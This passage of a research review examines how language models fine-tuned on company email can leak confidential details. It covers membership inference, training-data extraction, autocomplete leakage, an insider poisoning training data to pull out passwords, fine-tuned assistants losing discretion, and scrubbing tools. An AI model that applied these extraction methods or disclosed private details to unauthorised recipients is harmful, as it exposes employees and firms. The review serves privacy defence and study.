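Choosing the right name for a gap is a harder form of the same task. The competing versions of the sentence differ in only a few tokens, so the method has to detect a much smaller difference in the model's behaviour. Many methods that detect membership can't do this, although any method that can will also detect membership. In the court data, reconstruction still tended to succeed on the sentences with the strongest signs of membership, so a firm could use membership scores to find the messages most likely to leak.

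Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model also helps someone recognise a real secret among invented ones. If an assistant has produced twenty different closing dates for Fenbrook, the questioner can put each date into the same sentence and look for the version to which the fine-tuned model assigns a far higher probability than the base model does. This requires access to the probabilities, which ordinary chat windows don't show but some programming interfaces do, at least in part.

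Membership inference works much less well on general models. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), Luo, Chen and colleagues tried eight methods on mGPT, a family of multilingual models, using passages that contained email addresses. For the largest model, with 13 billion weights, the AUC scores clustered between 0.50 and 0.60. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) says fine-tuned models are more vulnerable because they are trained repeatedly on small datasets, which also increases memorisation. It also warns that some apparent successes on general models arose because the training texts and the comparison texts differed in other ways. This evidence suggests that membership inference is a greater risk for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own email than for one whose email makes up a tiny part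 of a general training set.

### Results from newer models

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) invented people so that their personal details would not overlap with earlier training data. They assigned these people medical and legal questions from Reddit, and a language model extended each question into a conversation in which an assistant used the person's details, for example to edit an email to a doctor. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on these conversations and tried to recover each person's city, email address and date of birth.

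The method keeps more possible answers under consideration than standard searches do. For cities and dates of birth, it also lowers the ranking of answers that the model ranks highly for everyone, such as big cities. The table shows how often the correct answer was among the top 50 for the medical data. A *redacted record* is the person's original conversation with the personal details removed.

| Detail and what the questioner has | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
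|---|---|---|
| Email address, from the name only | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Email address, from the redacted record | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| City, from the name only | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| City, from the redacted record | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Date of birth, from the name only | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Date of birth, from the redacted record | 0.0% | 2.6% |

The people were invented, but the base model could already guess about 8 per cent of their addresses within 50 attempts from the name alone. Without the "before" column, half the successes in the first row would have been mistaken for leaks. Fifty attempts is also a generous limit, and within the first five, the rate for email addresses rose only from 2.5 to 4.6 per cent.

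The questioner didn't need the person's own record to do well. When Furukawa and Oprea used text that matched the style of the training data but contained nothing about the person except the name, they recovered 22.3 per cent of the cities and 21.1 per cent of the email addresses, almost the same rates as with the redacted record. People who work at a company already have this advantage because they know what its emails look like.

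Larger models leaked more after the same training. With a short summary of the person's problem as context, fine-tuning changed the top-five rate for email addresses by −0.6 percentage points in a model with 3 billion weights, +4.8 in one with 7 billion and +13.8 in one with 14 billion. Leakage also rose in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though its weights stay on Google's servers. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned it through its commercial interface, which reveals the probabilities of only the 20 most likely next tokens. With only the person's name as context, the top-50 rate for email addresses rose from 5.5 to 13.2 per cent.

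In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) also used the Enron email, but with a *diffusion language model*. This kind of model starts from a text full of blanks and fills them in any order, using the words on both sides, so it is well suited to restoring redacted text. They consider an organisation that trains such a model on complete messages and later has to publish a redacted copy of them, perhaps under a court order.

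Researchers fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 Enron messages, with five passes over the data. They then gave the models 100-token passages in which only the email addresses or phone numbers were blank. LLaDA-8B restored 40.5 per cent of the addresses exactly, up from 1.4 per cent before fine-tuning, and 28.9 per cent of the phone numbers, up from 0.3 per cent. Dream-7B restored only 10.8 per cent of the addresses but 35.8 per cent of the phone numbers, the latter up from 0.1 per cent.

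Conventional models, which write from left to right, are no safer. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned one, LLaMA-2-7B, on the same data, and it produced 35.9 per cent of the addresses when given only the preceding text. Adding the ranking step devised by Lukas and colleagues raised the rate to about 50 per cent, higher than either diffusion model achieved. These figures are far above the 15 per cent for GPT-2, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to model size. Wang and Asokan looked for addresses instead of names, used a much smaller training set and trained for a fixed number of passes, whereas Lukas and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-back text no longer improved.

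Companies often train a model on general instructions after training it on their own material. When Wang and Asokan did this with LLaDA, the model produced fewer Enron addresses, but phone-number recovery stayed the same or rose slightly in three of the four test layouts. Later training on general instructions therefore does not reliably remove confidential details.

### Whether the models guess or remember

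A model can output a correct email address without having memorised it. Many employers build addresses from first and last names, so a model that has learned the pattern can produce the address of someone who never appeared in its training data. Luo and colleagues argue that this explains most reported leaks of personal details from general models.

Their *cue* score measures how much of the answer the prompt already gives away. It is roughly the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, as a fraction of the answer's length. If the answer is the phone number 555 0142 and the prompt contains the fax number 555 0143, the shared run is six of the seven digits, so the cue score is 0.86. They consider a test of memorisation fair only if it uses prompts with low cue scores.

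Given the 100 tokens that preceded each detail in its training data, the largest mGPT model reproduced 527 email addresses, about 1 per cent of those tested. The average cue score was 0.90 for the successes and 0.50 for the failures, and the success rate was close to zero for prompts scoring below 0.5. Many of the phone numbers it got right followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. Given names without the original text, the model produced the right address for 0.06 per cent of prompts. About 80 per cent of the recovered addresses were at Gmail, where many people use their names in their addresses.

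Luo and colleagues then ran the test on 16,826 cases with addresses that were not in the training data. At each cue level, the model succeeded about as often as it had with addresses from the training data. If unseen addresses are as easy to recover as seen ones, recovering an address is not evidence that the model memorised it.

They found similar results in the Enron email. GPT-J, a general model whose training data included the collection, produced 333 addresses from the preceding text, again about 1 per cent, and the successes had higher cues than the failures. It produced only 28 from names alone, half of them at general providers such as Hotmail. This fits the older results of Shao and colleagues, who had left out addresses at Enron. Their largest model got 109 addresses right when the prompt imitated the layout of an email, and 69 of these didn't match a passage in the training data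 word for word. The model got one right when they asked for the address in an ordinary sentence. The objection applies more strongly to *Sleeping Secrets* because its researchers derived each person's name from the address, which builds the pattern into the test and makes their control experiments essential.

Some earlier counts were also too high because models invent addresses. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) checked the output of seven general models against 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron part of their training data. With one set of 5,000 prompts, GPT-Neo-1.3B produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were on the list. It also produced 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, of which 15 were on the list. The others may include real details from elsewhere in the training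 data, but counting every plausible address as an Enron leak would have made the total about 60 times too high.

This check can't rule out lucky guesses, since an address the model builds from a pattern may happen to exist. Makhlouf and colleagues reply that the output exposes a real person's contact details either way. That is true, but it matters less to a company deciding whether to train on its email, because a model reveals nothing confidential by producing an address that a stranger could work out from a business card.

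Their results on repetition are harder to explain by guessing. Across all their tests, the models produced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data (0.2 per cent) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times (27 per cent). Someone applying the first-name, last-name rule would have no reason to favour the addresses that were repeated most. The rate for phone numbers rose similarly, from 1.4 to 26 per cent. In the Enron repetition experiment, recovery also rose with the number of copies.

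Phone numbers provide better evidence than email addresses because a person's name doesn't determine their number. In Wang and Asokan's experiment, the base models were given the same surrounding text as the fine-tuned ones but restored almost none of the numbers, so copying a nearby fax number is unlikely to explain the rise. Fine-tuning could have taught the models the opening digits that Enron's offices shared, but a guess at the last four would be right only once in 10,000 attempts, far below 29 or 36 per cent. The random codes that Schwarzschild and colleagues planted as canaries are even stronger evidence, because no pattern connects them to anything else.

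The email addresses that fine-tuned models produce probably reflect both memorisation and guessing. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA may not have known how Enron formed its addresses, and 10,000 messages would be enough to teach it. Some of the 40.5 per cent may therefore be guesses based on that rule. Furukawa and Oprea's results raise the same problem, since fine-tuning could also teach a model how their fictional addresses were formed and which cities were common. The dates of birth in their data follow no such rule, and the model recovered hardly any. Researchers can't separate memorisation from guessing by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model. They would need to question the fine-tuned model about similar people left out of its training data, as Luo and colleagues did for general models.

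This objection applies less to the names in the inference test. Lukas and colleagues drew the wrong candidates from the same data as the right ones, so merely favouring common Enron names would help a model little.

Luo and colleagues' low-cue rule excludes every address that closely follows its owner's name, so it can miss addresses that the model did memorise. Their results show that such addresses are poor evidence of memorisation, but don't show that models never memorise them. They also didn't test fine-tuned models. Their criticism is convincing for email addresses from general models, but it doesn't overturn the evidence from phone numbers and planted codes in fine-tuned ones.

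### From personal details to business secrets

Researchers concentrate on names, addresses and phone numbers because software can find them in a text and check whether the model has reproduced them. Lukas and colleagues point out that their tests would work for any sensitive material that someone can reliably identify. Business secrets are hard to identify reliably because no standard program can go through an archive and mark every sentence that would damage the company if it got out.

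The results are most informative about short, specific secrets that resemble phone numbers, such as a closing date, a bid price or the code name of a takeover target. Training stores these in the same way. A curious colleague might also try something close to the inference test. The Fenbrook technician could list the 365 possible closing dates or the firm's half-dozen sites and compare the model's score for each one.

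These success rates don't apply to secrets in general, because the average name in the Enron training data occurred about 12 times, while a secret might appear once or in hundreds of quoted copies. The tests also miss paraphrases and show little about whether a model can reproduce the substance of a long argument, which depends on many sentences rather than one rare string.

The objection about guessing is weaker for most business secrets, because a model can't use a naming rule to get from "Fenbrook" to "30 June". But it might infer that a site is in trouble from messages the questioner could legitimately read, such as reports of falling orders and an unrenewed lease. A correct answer would then not show that the model had memorised the confidential thread, even if it caused the same alarm.

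Leakage generally rose with model size in experiments by Lukas and colleagues, Makhlouf and colleagues, and Furukawa and Oprea, so the GPT-2 figures are more likely to understate than overstate what a much larger model would reveal after similar training. Szep and colleagues' results showed that this trend isn't universal. The evidence also rests heavily on one company's email. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) adds a second archive, of about 174,000 emails between members of the World Wide Web Consortium, but email from a web standards body is an imperfect substitute for email from a firm planning redundancies.

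False answers limit what someone can learn by questioning any of these models. About two-thirds of the names GPT-2 produced in the Enron extraction test were not in the training email. An invented closing date can look as plausible as the real one, and the technician would need another source, or access to the model's probabilities, to know which to believe. Colleagues who don't check could still act on a false date, and the company might be unable to correct it without revealing the real plan.

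## How secrets reach colleagues when the model is used only internally

A firm that keeps its model in-house can reasonably argue that most of the experiments on deliberate questioning don't apply to it. Competitors and journalists can't question a model that only staff can reach, so the messages never leave the firm. The users are employees, whom the firm has vetted and can discipline. They use the writing assistant to write emails, and few would think to rank 365 possible closing dates to uncover a secret.

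Limiting the Fenbrook firm's model to staff leaves at most 1,000 people who can query it, and the firm can log what they type. But the eight people in the thread were keeping the plan from their own colleagues, who could still learn it from the model. Even an employee the firm trusts in general may not be someone who should read a particular message. An honest technician who learns the closing date may still warn friends before the firm has started its legal consultation.

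Secrets can also leave the firm even when only staff use the model, because they use it to write to customers and suppliers. A phrase the model learned from a confidential thread can go out in a routine email, and the sender has no reason to suspect where it came from.

### Where the permission check disappears

If a technician tries to open an email thread she isn't allowed to read, the mail server checks her account against the list of permitted readers and refuses. Software running a model fine-tuned on that email can confirm that she is an employee, but it can't check whether she is allowed to read the message behind a suggestion, because the model's weights don't record which messages the suggestion came from.

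Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, warn that access controls "can completely break down" when a model fine-tuned on separately protected data serves people with different access rights. Bhatt and colleagues describe the same failure and add that the usual safeguard, data loss prevention software, doesn't help. Many firms use this software to scan text for sensitive patterns such as card numbers, but it can't determine whether an answer came from material the recipient may not read. A date such as "30 June" is harmless in most emails, so a usable filter has to let it through, even when the date is confidential.

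Firms that want a capable assistant still have a practical reason to train one model on everyone's mail, even though this removes their internal boundaries. *DOMBA* (2024) reports that the alternative, a separate model for each level of access, can make the models much less useful because each has too little text to learn from. It gives the example of a model trained on one department's email, which may not learn to write good emails for the organisation.

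Google's Smart Compose worked the same way on a much larger scale. Carlini and colleagues note that each of its millions of users received predictions drawn from the email of every user in the training data. But most of those users were strangers to one another, so a stray phrase about Fenbrook would have meant nothing to a typical Gmail user, whereas anyone at the firm would understand it immediately.

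### From the thread to a colleague's screen

Suppose the firm fine-tunes a model on all 1,000 mailboxes and builds it into the mail program as an autocomplete feature. An office assistant at Fenbrook, who doesn't know about the plan, is writing to the cleaning contractor and types "We would like to extend the contract at Fenbrook until". A base model might suggest "the end of the year", but the fine-tuned model may suggest "30 June" because it has processed the closing date up to 288 times near the word "Fenbrook".

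The program shows the date in grey after the cursor. She might assume it's a sensible default, accept it and send the email. The contractor would then also learn when the firm expects to stop needing cleaners. Or she might wonder why the date is so early and type "because", and the model might suggest "the site will close". She hasn't tried to find anything confidential, and the mail server's log correctly shows that she never opened the thread.

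The example assumes that the model still links Fenbrook with the date when it completes a sentence about cleaning. Models are most likely to reproduce a memorised string after the words that preceded it in training, so the chance that any one suggestion reveals the closure could be very small. But if the 140 people at Fenbrook each trigger five suggestions a day about the site's future, they see 14,000 in 20 working days. If each suggestion has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the closure, the probability that at least one does is about 75 per cent. The inputs are invented, but they show why a leak that would be hard to provoke on purpose could still happen by chance.

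### What colleagues already know

Employees know the names and house style used at their company. This helps them if they deliberately probe a model for secrets, and it also makes them more likely than outsiders to draw one out by accident.

Szep and colleagues measured how much knowing the text before a name helps to recover the name. Their success rate rose sharply when they lengthened that text from 25 tokens (roughly 19 words) to 50 (roughly 38 words). Longer passages usually added little, though the exact pattern varied between their collections. A colleague can often supply suitable text of that length by copying the opening of a standard personnel notice or the part of a thread that someone forwarded. The exact wording may not be necessary, since text in the right style worked almost as well in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment.

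Employees can also tell which of the model's answers are likely to be true. They can check names against the staff directory, and would know at once whether a suggested closing date fits with a cancelled recruitment drive.

### Leakage during ordinary work

Models repeat training text even when users only want help with a task. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave 11 general models 3,696 everyday writing requests, such as a travel post about Rwanda or a tutorial on setting up a web server. They searched 10 terabytes of web text for passages matching the models' answers. Depending on the model, 7 to 15 per cent of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in that text.

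Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and some of the matches were stock phrases. However, people given comparable tasks copied much less, and the typical human text contained no match. The models' news articles also overlapped with the web almost twice as much when they covered events from before the end of the training data as when they covered later events, which is hard to explain by stock phrases alone. Long copies were rare, with about 2.5 per cent of the answers containing a match of 100 characters and about 0.01 per cent containing one of 1,000.

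Factual explanations overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative writing did. This is a concern for a workplace assistant, which explains procedures far more often than it does creative writing. The percentages can't be applied to a mail archive, because popular web pages may appear many times in general training data, but they show that a model can reproduce its training text even when nobody is trying to make it do so.

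In a smaller experiment on company email, Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 149 Enron emails through OpenAI's commercial service (*Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*). They chose the emails by hand from about 600, leaving out newsletters, automatic notices and anything longer than 256 words. The model was trained to write the body of an email from its subject line, as a staff assistant might.

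The researchers then gave the model the 149 subject lines from its training and 255 new ones, five times each, and counted the details in its output that also occurred in the training emails.

| Subject lines | Requests | Training details in the output | Share of all training details | Share of the output's details that were in the training emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 745 | 236 | 27.83% | 13.16% |
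| New | 1,275 | 223 | 26.29% | 5.71% |

The paper's text reverses the percentages, but the table fits the paper's statement that new subject lines leaked slightly less. The second row matters more for internal use because someone writing an email on a new subject could receive names and dates from other people's messages. The new subject lines drew out almost as many details in total as the original ones, though with many more requests.

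The 26 per cent figure still overstates the danger considerably. The model was trained on only 149 emails, so each one influenced it far more than a message in a real archive would. The definition of a personal detail was also very broad. Of the 223 details, 88 were organisations, 67 were dates and 68 were people, some given only as a first name or surname. The list includes the California Independent System Operator, a public body that anyone writing about the state's electricity market would mention, and dates such as 3 October 2001, which a model could easily produce while inventing a plausible Enron email.

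Sun and colleagues also didn't subtract what GPT-3 could produce before fine-tuning. They considered this unnecessary because more of the output was obviously specific to Enron. But Enron's collapse was so heavily reported that the base model may already have been able to produce many of the names. The experiment is good evidence that details from one email can appear in another during routine use, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a company.

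Their other test did exclude details that the base model also produced. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to sort Enron emails into seven folders, so it should have output only folder names. Each training email ended with a marker that told the model to give the label. When the researchers left the marker out, the model wrote long passages instead. After 1,800 such requests, half of them blank and half containing random web text, they had recovered 256 details that the base model had not produced in the same number of attempts, or about 4 per cent of the details in the training emails. Only about one in 40 of the details in the output was genuine, and the count again includes organisations, numbers and sums of money. Even so, a firm shouldn't assume that a model trained only to sort emails can't reveal details from them.

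### Counting what autocomplete gives away

An autocomplete feature shows the user only the top suggestion and none of the probabilities, which is less than most experiments assume. Inan and colleagues designed a test for this situation, called the *tab attack* after the key that accepts a suggestion.

The tester runs the trained model through its own training text. At each position, the tester gives the model the preceding words and checks whether its top suggestion matches the next word. An unbroken run of correct suggestions forms a string that someone could obtain by typing the words before it and pressing Tab repeatedly. The tester then counts how many people's text contains that string. Suggesting a string that only one person ever wrote may reveal something about that person, whereas suggesting "very much" reveals nothing if the phrase occurs in thousands of people's messages.

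Inan and colleagues applied the test to a small word-prediction model they had trained on Reddit posts from about 4.4 million users. The model produced 3,757 strings that each appeared in only one user's posts. Most of the long strings came from automated accounts. Of the 759 strings with more than nine tokens, 728 occurred at least 50 times in the posts, including a notice that a moderation bot had repeated 5,377 times. A comparison model trained only on news produced 159 of the users' unique strings, so some of the total was predictable English.

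To separate predictable strings from memorised ones, Inan and colleagues compared each string's perplexity under the two kinds of model. They took the string with the largest ratio and reported its logarithm:

leakage = log (perplexity under the comparison model ÷ perplexity under the trained model)

The largest log ratio of the comparison model's perplexity to the trained model's was 17.75 among all the unique strings and 4.60 among those that occurred only once. If the logarithm is natural, 4.60 means that the trained model's perplexity on the worst single-occurrence string was about a hundredth of the comparison model's. Repetition therefore accounted for most of the extreme cases, but the model had also learned at least one string from a single occurrence.

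For a model that builds words from fragments, the raw count is even less informative, and the perplexity comparison is much more useful. When Inan and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on other Reddit posts, it reproduced 333,099 unique strings, but its base model already reproduced 115,920. Many of the strings were odd sequences of word fragments or text that the model could copy from earlier in the same post.

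The test supplies the original preceding words, which a colleague may not know, so it can overstate what people would see. It can also miss a string that appears only after different words. Real products often hide low-confidence suggestions, but Inan and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee safety. The model is likely to predict a memorised string with high confidence, so a confidence threshold may still let the secret through.

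For a company, the test's bigger weakness is that it looks only for strings unique to one user. It would miss the Fenbrook closing date, which is in eight mailboxes. Google's check that Smart Compose had memorised only phrases common to several users has the same limitation. Both protect individuals' secrets from strangers, but a company also has to keep a small group's secrets from other employees. It could adapt the test to count strings that appear only in messages a given employee isn't allowed to open.

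### Employees who can write the training data

Some employees will try to get secrets out of the model. If the firm trains it on staff email, any employee can add text to the training data by sending a message, an ability outside attackers usually lack.

In *Active Data Pattern Extraction Attacks on Generative Language Models*, Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues studied this possibility for a smart-reply feature, which reads an incoming message and offers three short answers. Their example attacker is an employee whose organisation trains the feature on staff email. The employee could set up two accounts and send messages from one to the other.

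The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 100,000 message-and-reply pairs from Reddit. They inserted 100 invented secrets of each kind into some of the replies, always after the same label, as in "password kamikaze". To teach the model to answer "Give me all passwords" with a list, they added the attacker's own pairs, in which the reply to that message was a list of dummy passwords. After training, the attacker sent the same message and 19 slight variations and looked for the inserted secrets among the suggested replies.

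The table gives the average number of secrets recovered out of 100 when each secret appeared ten times in the training data. An attacker who can see the fine-tuned model's probabilities compares them with those of the original GPT-2. Anyone can download the original, and a developer on the firm's own IT team may well have access to both models.

| Type of secret | From the suggested replies | From the probabilities |
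|---|---|---|
| First part of an email address | 21.8 | 32.0 |
| Password | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| Email name with its password | 17.0 | 31.0 |

When each secret appeared only once, the attacker recovered none from the replies and one email name from the probabilities, so the higher numbers are unlikely to come from lucky guessing. The result also limits the threat to material that people repeat. The attacker would probably not have recovered a password pasted into one chat, but the most heavily quoted messages in the Fenbrook thread would appear far more than ten times.

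People want three different replies to choose from, so developers favour methods that vary the output, but this variety also increased the leakage. With a method that varied its choices at random, 20 requests to GPT-2 produced about 30 passwords, compared with 15 for a more conservative search that tended to return three near-identical replies. Performance on held-back text was best after two passes of training. Stopping there instead of after ten cut the average number of email names exposed from 21.8 to 3.0, but an average of 22.4 passwords were still exposed.

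The study used a small, old model and Reddit conversations, and its fixed labels made the secrets unusually easy to ask for. People at work don't always write "password" before a password. But a technician who knows that managers write "will close on" before a date could imitate that pattern in a few messages to herself, if she sent them before the firm collected its training data.

### When the model loses its discretion

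A workplace assistant can also give away a secret that isn't in its weights. Many assistants read the user's mail and calendar to help with a task, and they must judge which facts belong in a message to a particular person. Suppose the head of finance, who may read the whole Fenbrook thread, asks for a note to the site's staff about summer holidays. The assistant looks up the thread and writes that leave after 30 June won't be necessary. It was allowed to read the thread for the user, but it should not have told the staff what it found there.

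Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that fine-tuning can damage this judgement even when the training data contains no secrets. They wrote 3,000 office requests, each with two answers. In one set of answers, the assistant freely used whatever it found in the user's files and past conversations. In the other, it either used only what the user had supplied or asked first. They trained separate copies of six models on the two sets, then tested them on 493 scenarios in which the model had to decide whether to include someone's private information in a message. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

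| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on proactive answers | After training on cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

GPT-4.1 scored 5.6 per cent on a question with two possible answers, which is far below chance. It approved about 94 per cent of the improper disclosures, so its errors were systematic and not the result of confusion about privacy.

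The proactive answers were arguably not harmless, however. They were generated with instructions to write replies that seemed helpful but crossed boundaries, so the models may have learned what they were taught. The cautious answers weren't entirely harmless either. Goel and colleagues call the loss in the models trained on them negligible, but their figures show GPT-4o falling by 16 percentage points and two other models by 10 or more.

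Their tests with existing datasets are more relevant to a firm that means no harm. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 real customer-support conversations, and the scores fell by 17 and 19 per cent of their original values. Conversations about people's feelings lowered them by 24 and 20 per cent, while school mathematics problems made almost no difference. Adding irrelevant personal profiles to the emotional conversations increased the drop to as much as 33 per cent in GPT-4o mini. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and resistance to harmful requests barely changed, so a firm that relied on those tests would not notice the problem.

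Goel and colleagues did not train on workplace email, but a similar effect is plausible because email shares several features with the training data that caused the problem, including personal facts, sympathetic exchanges and habitual helpfulness. In the main test, models only judged whether a disclosure would be acceptable. In a separate test, they wrote messages using a store of personal facts, and the models trained on proactive answers did about 15 per cent worse on average. In one example, the assistant had to ask a team leader for a change of project. The original GPT-4.1 gave a vague reason about schedules, while the fine-tuned version mentioned the user's "licensing situation", a reference to a suspended professional licence.

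Loss of discretion and memorisation are different problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. Removing every secret from the training text would stop the model memorising them, but the customer-support result suggests that it could still become less discreet. Checking the user's permissions before a search doesn't help when the user is entitled to see the document but the recipient isn't. The loss of discretion seems to come from the change to the weights, because Goel and colleagues found no significant decline in discretion when they put up to 256 examples of proactive help in the prompt without any training.

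### The lack of public incidents

A search of news coverage found no public case of a model trained on an organisation's mail revealing a confidential message to a colleague. The nearest real event that Bhatt and colleagues cite comes from a November 2024 news report that Microsoft Copilot customers had discovered it could let them read personnel documents and the chief executive's email. Copilot was looking up documents, so the model didn't need to have memorised them. The case still shows that employees do come across material they shouldn't have when a firm connects an assistant to its files.

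The absence of reported cases is weak evidence that leaks don't happen. The office assistant who saw "30 June" on her screen would probably never learn that it came from a confidential thread. If she complained, the firm would struggle to show whether the model had memorised the date or guessed it, and would have little reason to publicise the answer. Reports may also be lacking because few such models are in use so far. Bhatt and colleagues say business groups told them that the risk of leaks and the lack of strong controls remain major barriers to adopting AI tools.

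A firm could look for leaks before anyone complains by planting canaries (unique made-up phrases) in threads that only a few people may read, varying how often each one appears, and searching the assistant's everyday output to other staff for them. This would test whether internal use is safe under normal working conditions. No published experiment has done this with a company's full archive.

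## Scrubbing sensitive content before training

A firm can *scrub* its messages before training a model on them, which means finding sensitive strings and removing or replacing them. A model can't memorise a password that was never in its training data. But scrubbing protects only what the software finds, and software is much better at finding names and numbers than confidential plans.

### Choosing what to leave out

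The simplest step is to leave out whole mailboxes or folders, much as Google agreed to exclude Spirit's health and disciplinary records. Suppose the Fenbrook firm excludes the mailboxes of the chief executive, the lawyer and the head of personnel. The closure thread is in eight mailboxes, so five copies remain.

Filtering by participant works better. If the firm drops every message that any of those three people sent or received, it removes the whole thread from all eight mailboxes. It also removes a lot of harmless mail, because the chief executive is copied into so much of it. The filter still misses a separate note in which the head of finance tells an assistant to have the severance money ready by the end of June.

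Removing duplicates should come next, before the software looks for names, because it leaves fewer passages to check and fewer chances to miss something.

### Finding names and numbers

A *tagger* is a program that marks sensitive items in text. Simple taggers look for patterns, such as the grouping of digits in a US social security number. Names have no fixed pattern, so other taggers use a trained model to predict from the surrounding words whether a word like "Will" is a name or a verb. More recently, developers have used general language models to list the personal details in a passage.

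A tagger's recall is the share of real items it finds. Lukas and colleagues cite a recall of 97 per cent for names in clinical records and 80 per cent for care unit numbers. At 97 per cent recall, an archive with a million mentions of names would still contain 30,000 of them after scrubbing.

People whose names come up often are more likely to be exposed. If the tagger has a 3 per cent chance of missing each mention, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of n mentions is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. That is 31 per cent for a name that appears 12 times, about the average in the Enron training data. Real misses tend to cluster, because a tagger that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it repeatedly. Clustering means that fewer people are exposed, but each of them is exposed more often.

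Several recent experiments measured recall on email or similarly informal text. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 taggers, eight of them language models, on text that included 58,636 Enron emails. It recommends combining 13 of them and replacing anything that at least one marks. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) trained taggers on German email. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared two widely used free tools, spaCy and Presidio, with a small language model on invented messages full of typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five taggers on invented text in 25 languages.

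| Tagger | Text | What it had to find | Recall | Missed per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 taggers, any one is enough | Enron email | People's names | 99.1% | 9,400 |
| At least two taggers must agree | Enron email | People's names | 83.1% | 169,000 |
| Best tagger trained on email | German email | 14 types of personal detail | 93.7% | 62,900 |
| spaCy | Messy messages | People's names | 95.1% | 49,000 |
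| Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model | Messy messages | People's names | 77.7% | 223,000 |
| spaCy | Messy messages | Places | 45.7% | 543,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Messy messages | Places | 47.1% | 529,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 languages | Highly sensitive details, such as health | 77% | 230,000 |
| Presidio | 25 languages | Highly sensitive details, such as health | 7% | 930,000 |

The 13 taggers together left only 62 per cent of the other text untouched, which makes the first row less reassuring. A writing assistant trained on such text would not write well. The true damage may be smaller. Maier and colleagues took their list of real names from message headers, so some of the "ordinary" text that the taggers replaced may have been names that appeared only in the body of a message. Even with all 13 taggers, 1.6 per cent of the messages, or about 940 emails, still named someone.

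Language models are not always better taggers. Qwen2.5-3B found fewer names than spaCy and gave unreadable output for 14 of 560 messages. It also labelled many credit card numbers as social security numbers. Zafar and Nowaczyk count these as misses, but a firm that blanks out everything the tagger marks would still remove them. Larger language models are much better at finding details without a fixed form. For shortened mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, Vats and colleagues measured a recall of 84 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2 per cent for Presidio. Their test covers 25 languages, and its density of personal details differs from that of an ordinary English mailbox, so the gap between the tools is more useful than the exact rates.

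The low figures for places matter to the Fenbrook firm. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that taggers struggled with uncommon town names such as "Kellieborough", and they would probably struggle with a site called Fenbrook too.

Tools for detecting sensitive content vary widely in accuracy, even on numbers with a strict format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 documents, compared four tools on 1,773 of them. Presidio found 97 per cent of the documents that contained a social security number, Google's service 93 per cent, Amazon's 77 per cent and Microsoft's 70 per cent. The auditors recorded eleven types of sensitive detail, seven of which none of the tools could detect, and ended up marking the documents by hand.

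Recall also depends on what the testers count as sensitive. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled a public test set under a stricter written definition. For five kinds of number, including passports and credit cards, between 59 and 86 per cent of the labels found in either version appeared only in the original. One original label marked a passport number in the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which doesn't mention a passport. A supplier's advertised recall is therefore a poor guide to how much a tagger will catch in a particular firm's mail. To find out, the firm would need to test the tagger on its own messages, using its own list of what to remove.

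### Masks, labels and pseudonyms

Once the tagger marks an item, the firm has to decide what to replace it with. Suppose the Fenbrook site manager is called Dana Whitlock.

| Replacement | Scrubbed sentence | What the model can still learn | What someone trying to identify her can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mask | XXXX is on sick leave | Sentence structure | The rest of the sentence |
| Label | PERSON is on sick leave | That a person belongs here | The rest of the sentence |
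| Consistent pseudonym | Helen Marsh is on sick leave | Natural sentences and who deals with whom | Every sentence about "Helen Marsh" |

Lukas and colleagues used masks, which they consider the most private of these options. If a person is always given the same pseudonym, such as "Helen Marsh", one message may show that she runs a site, another that she has a daughter at a particular school, and a third that she is ill. Someone who identifies her from any one of these messages will know that the others are about her too.

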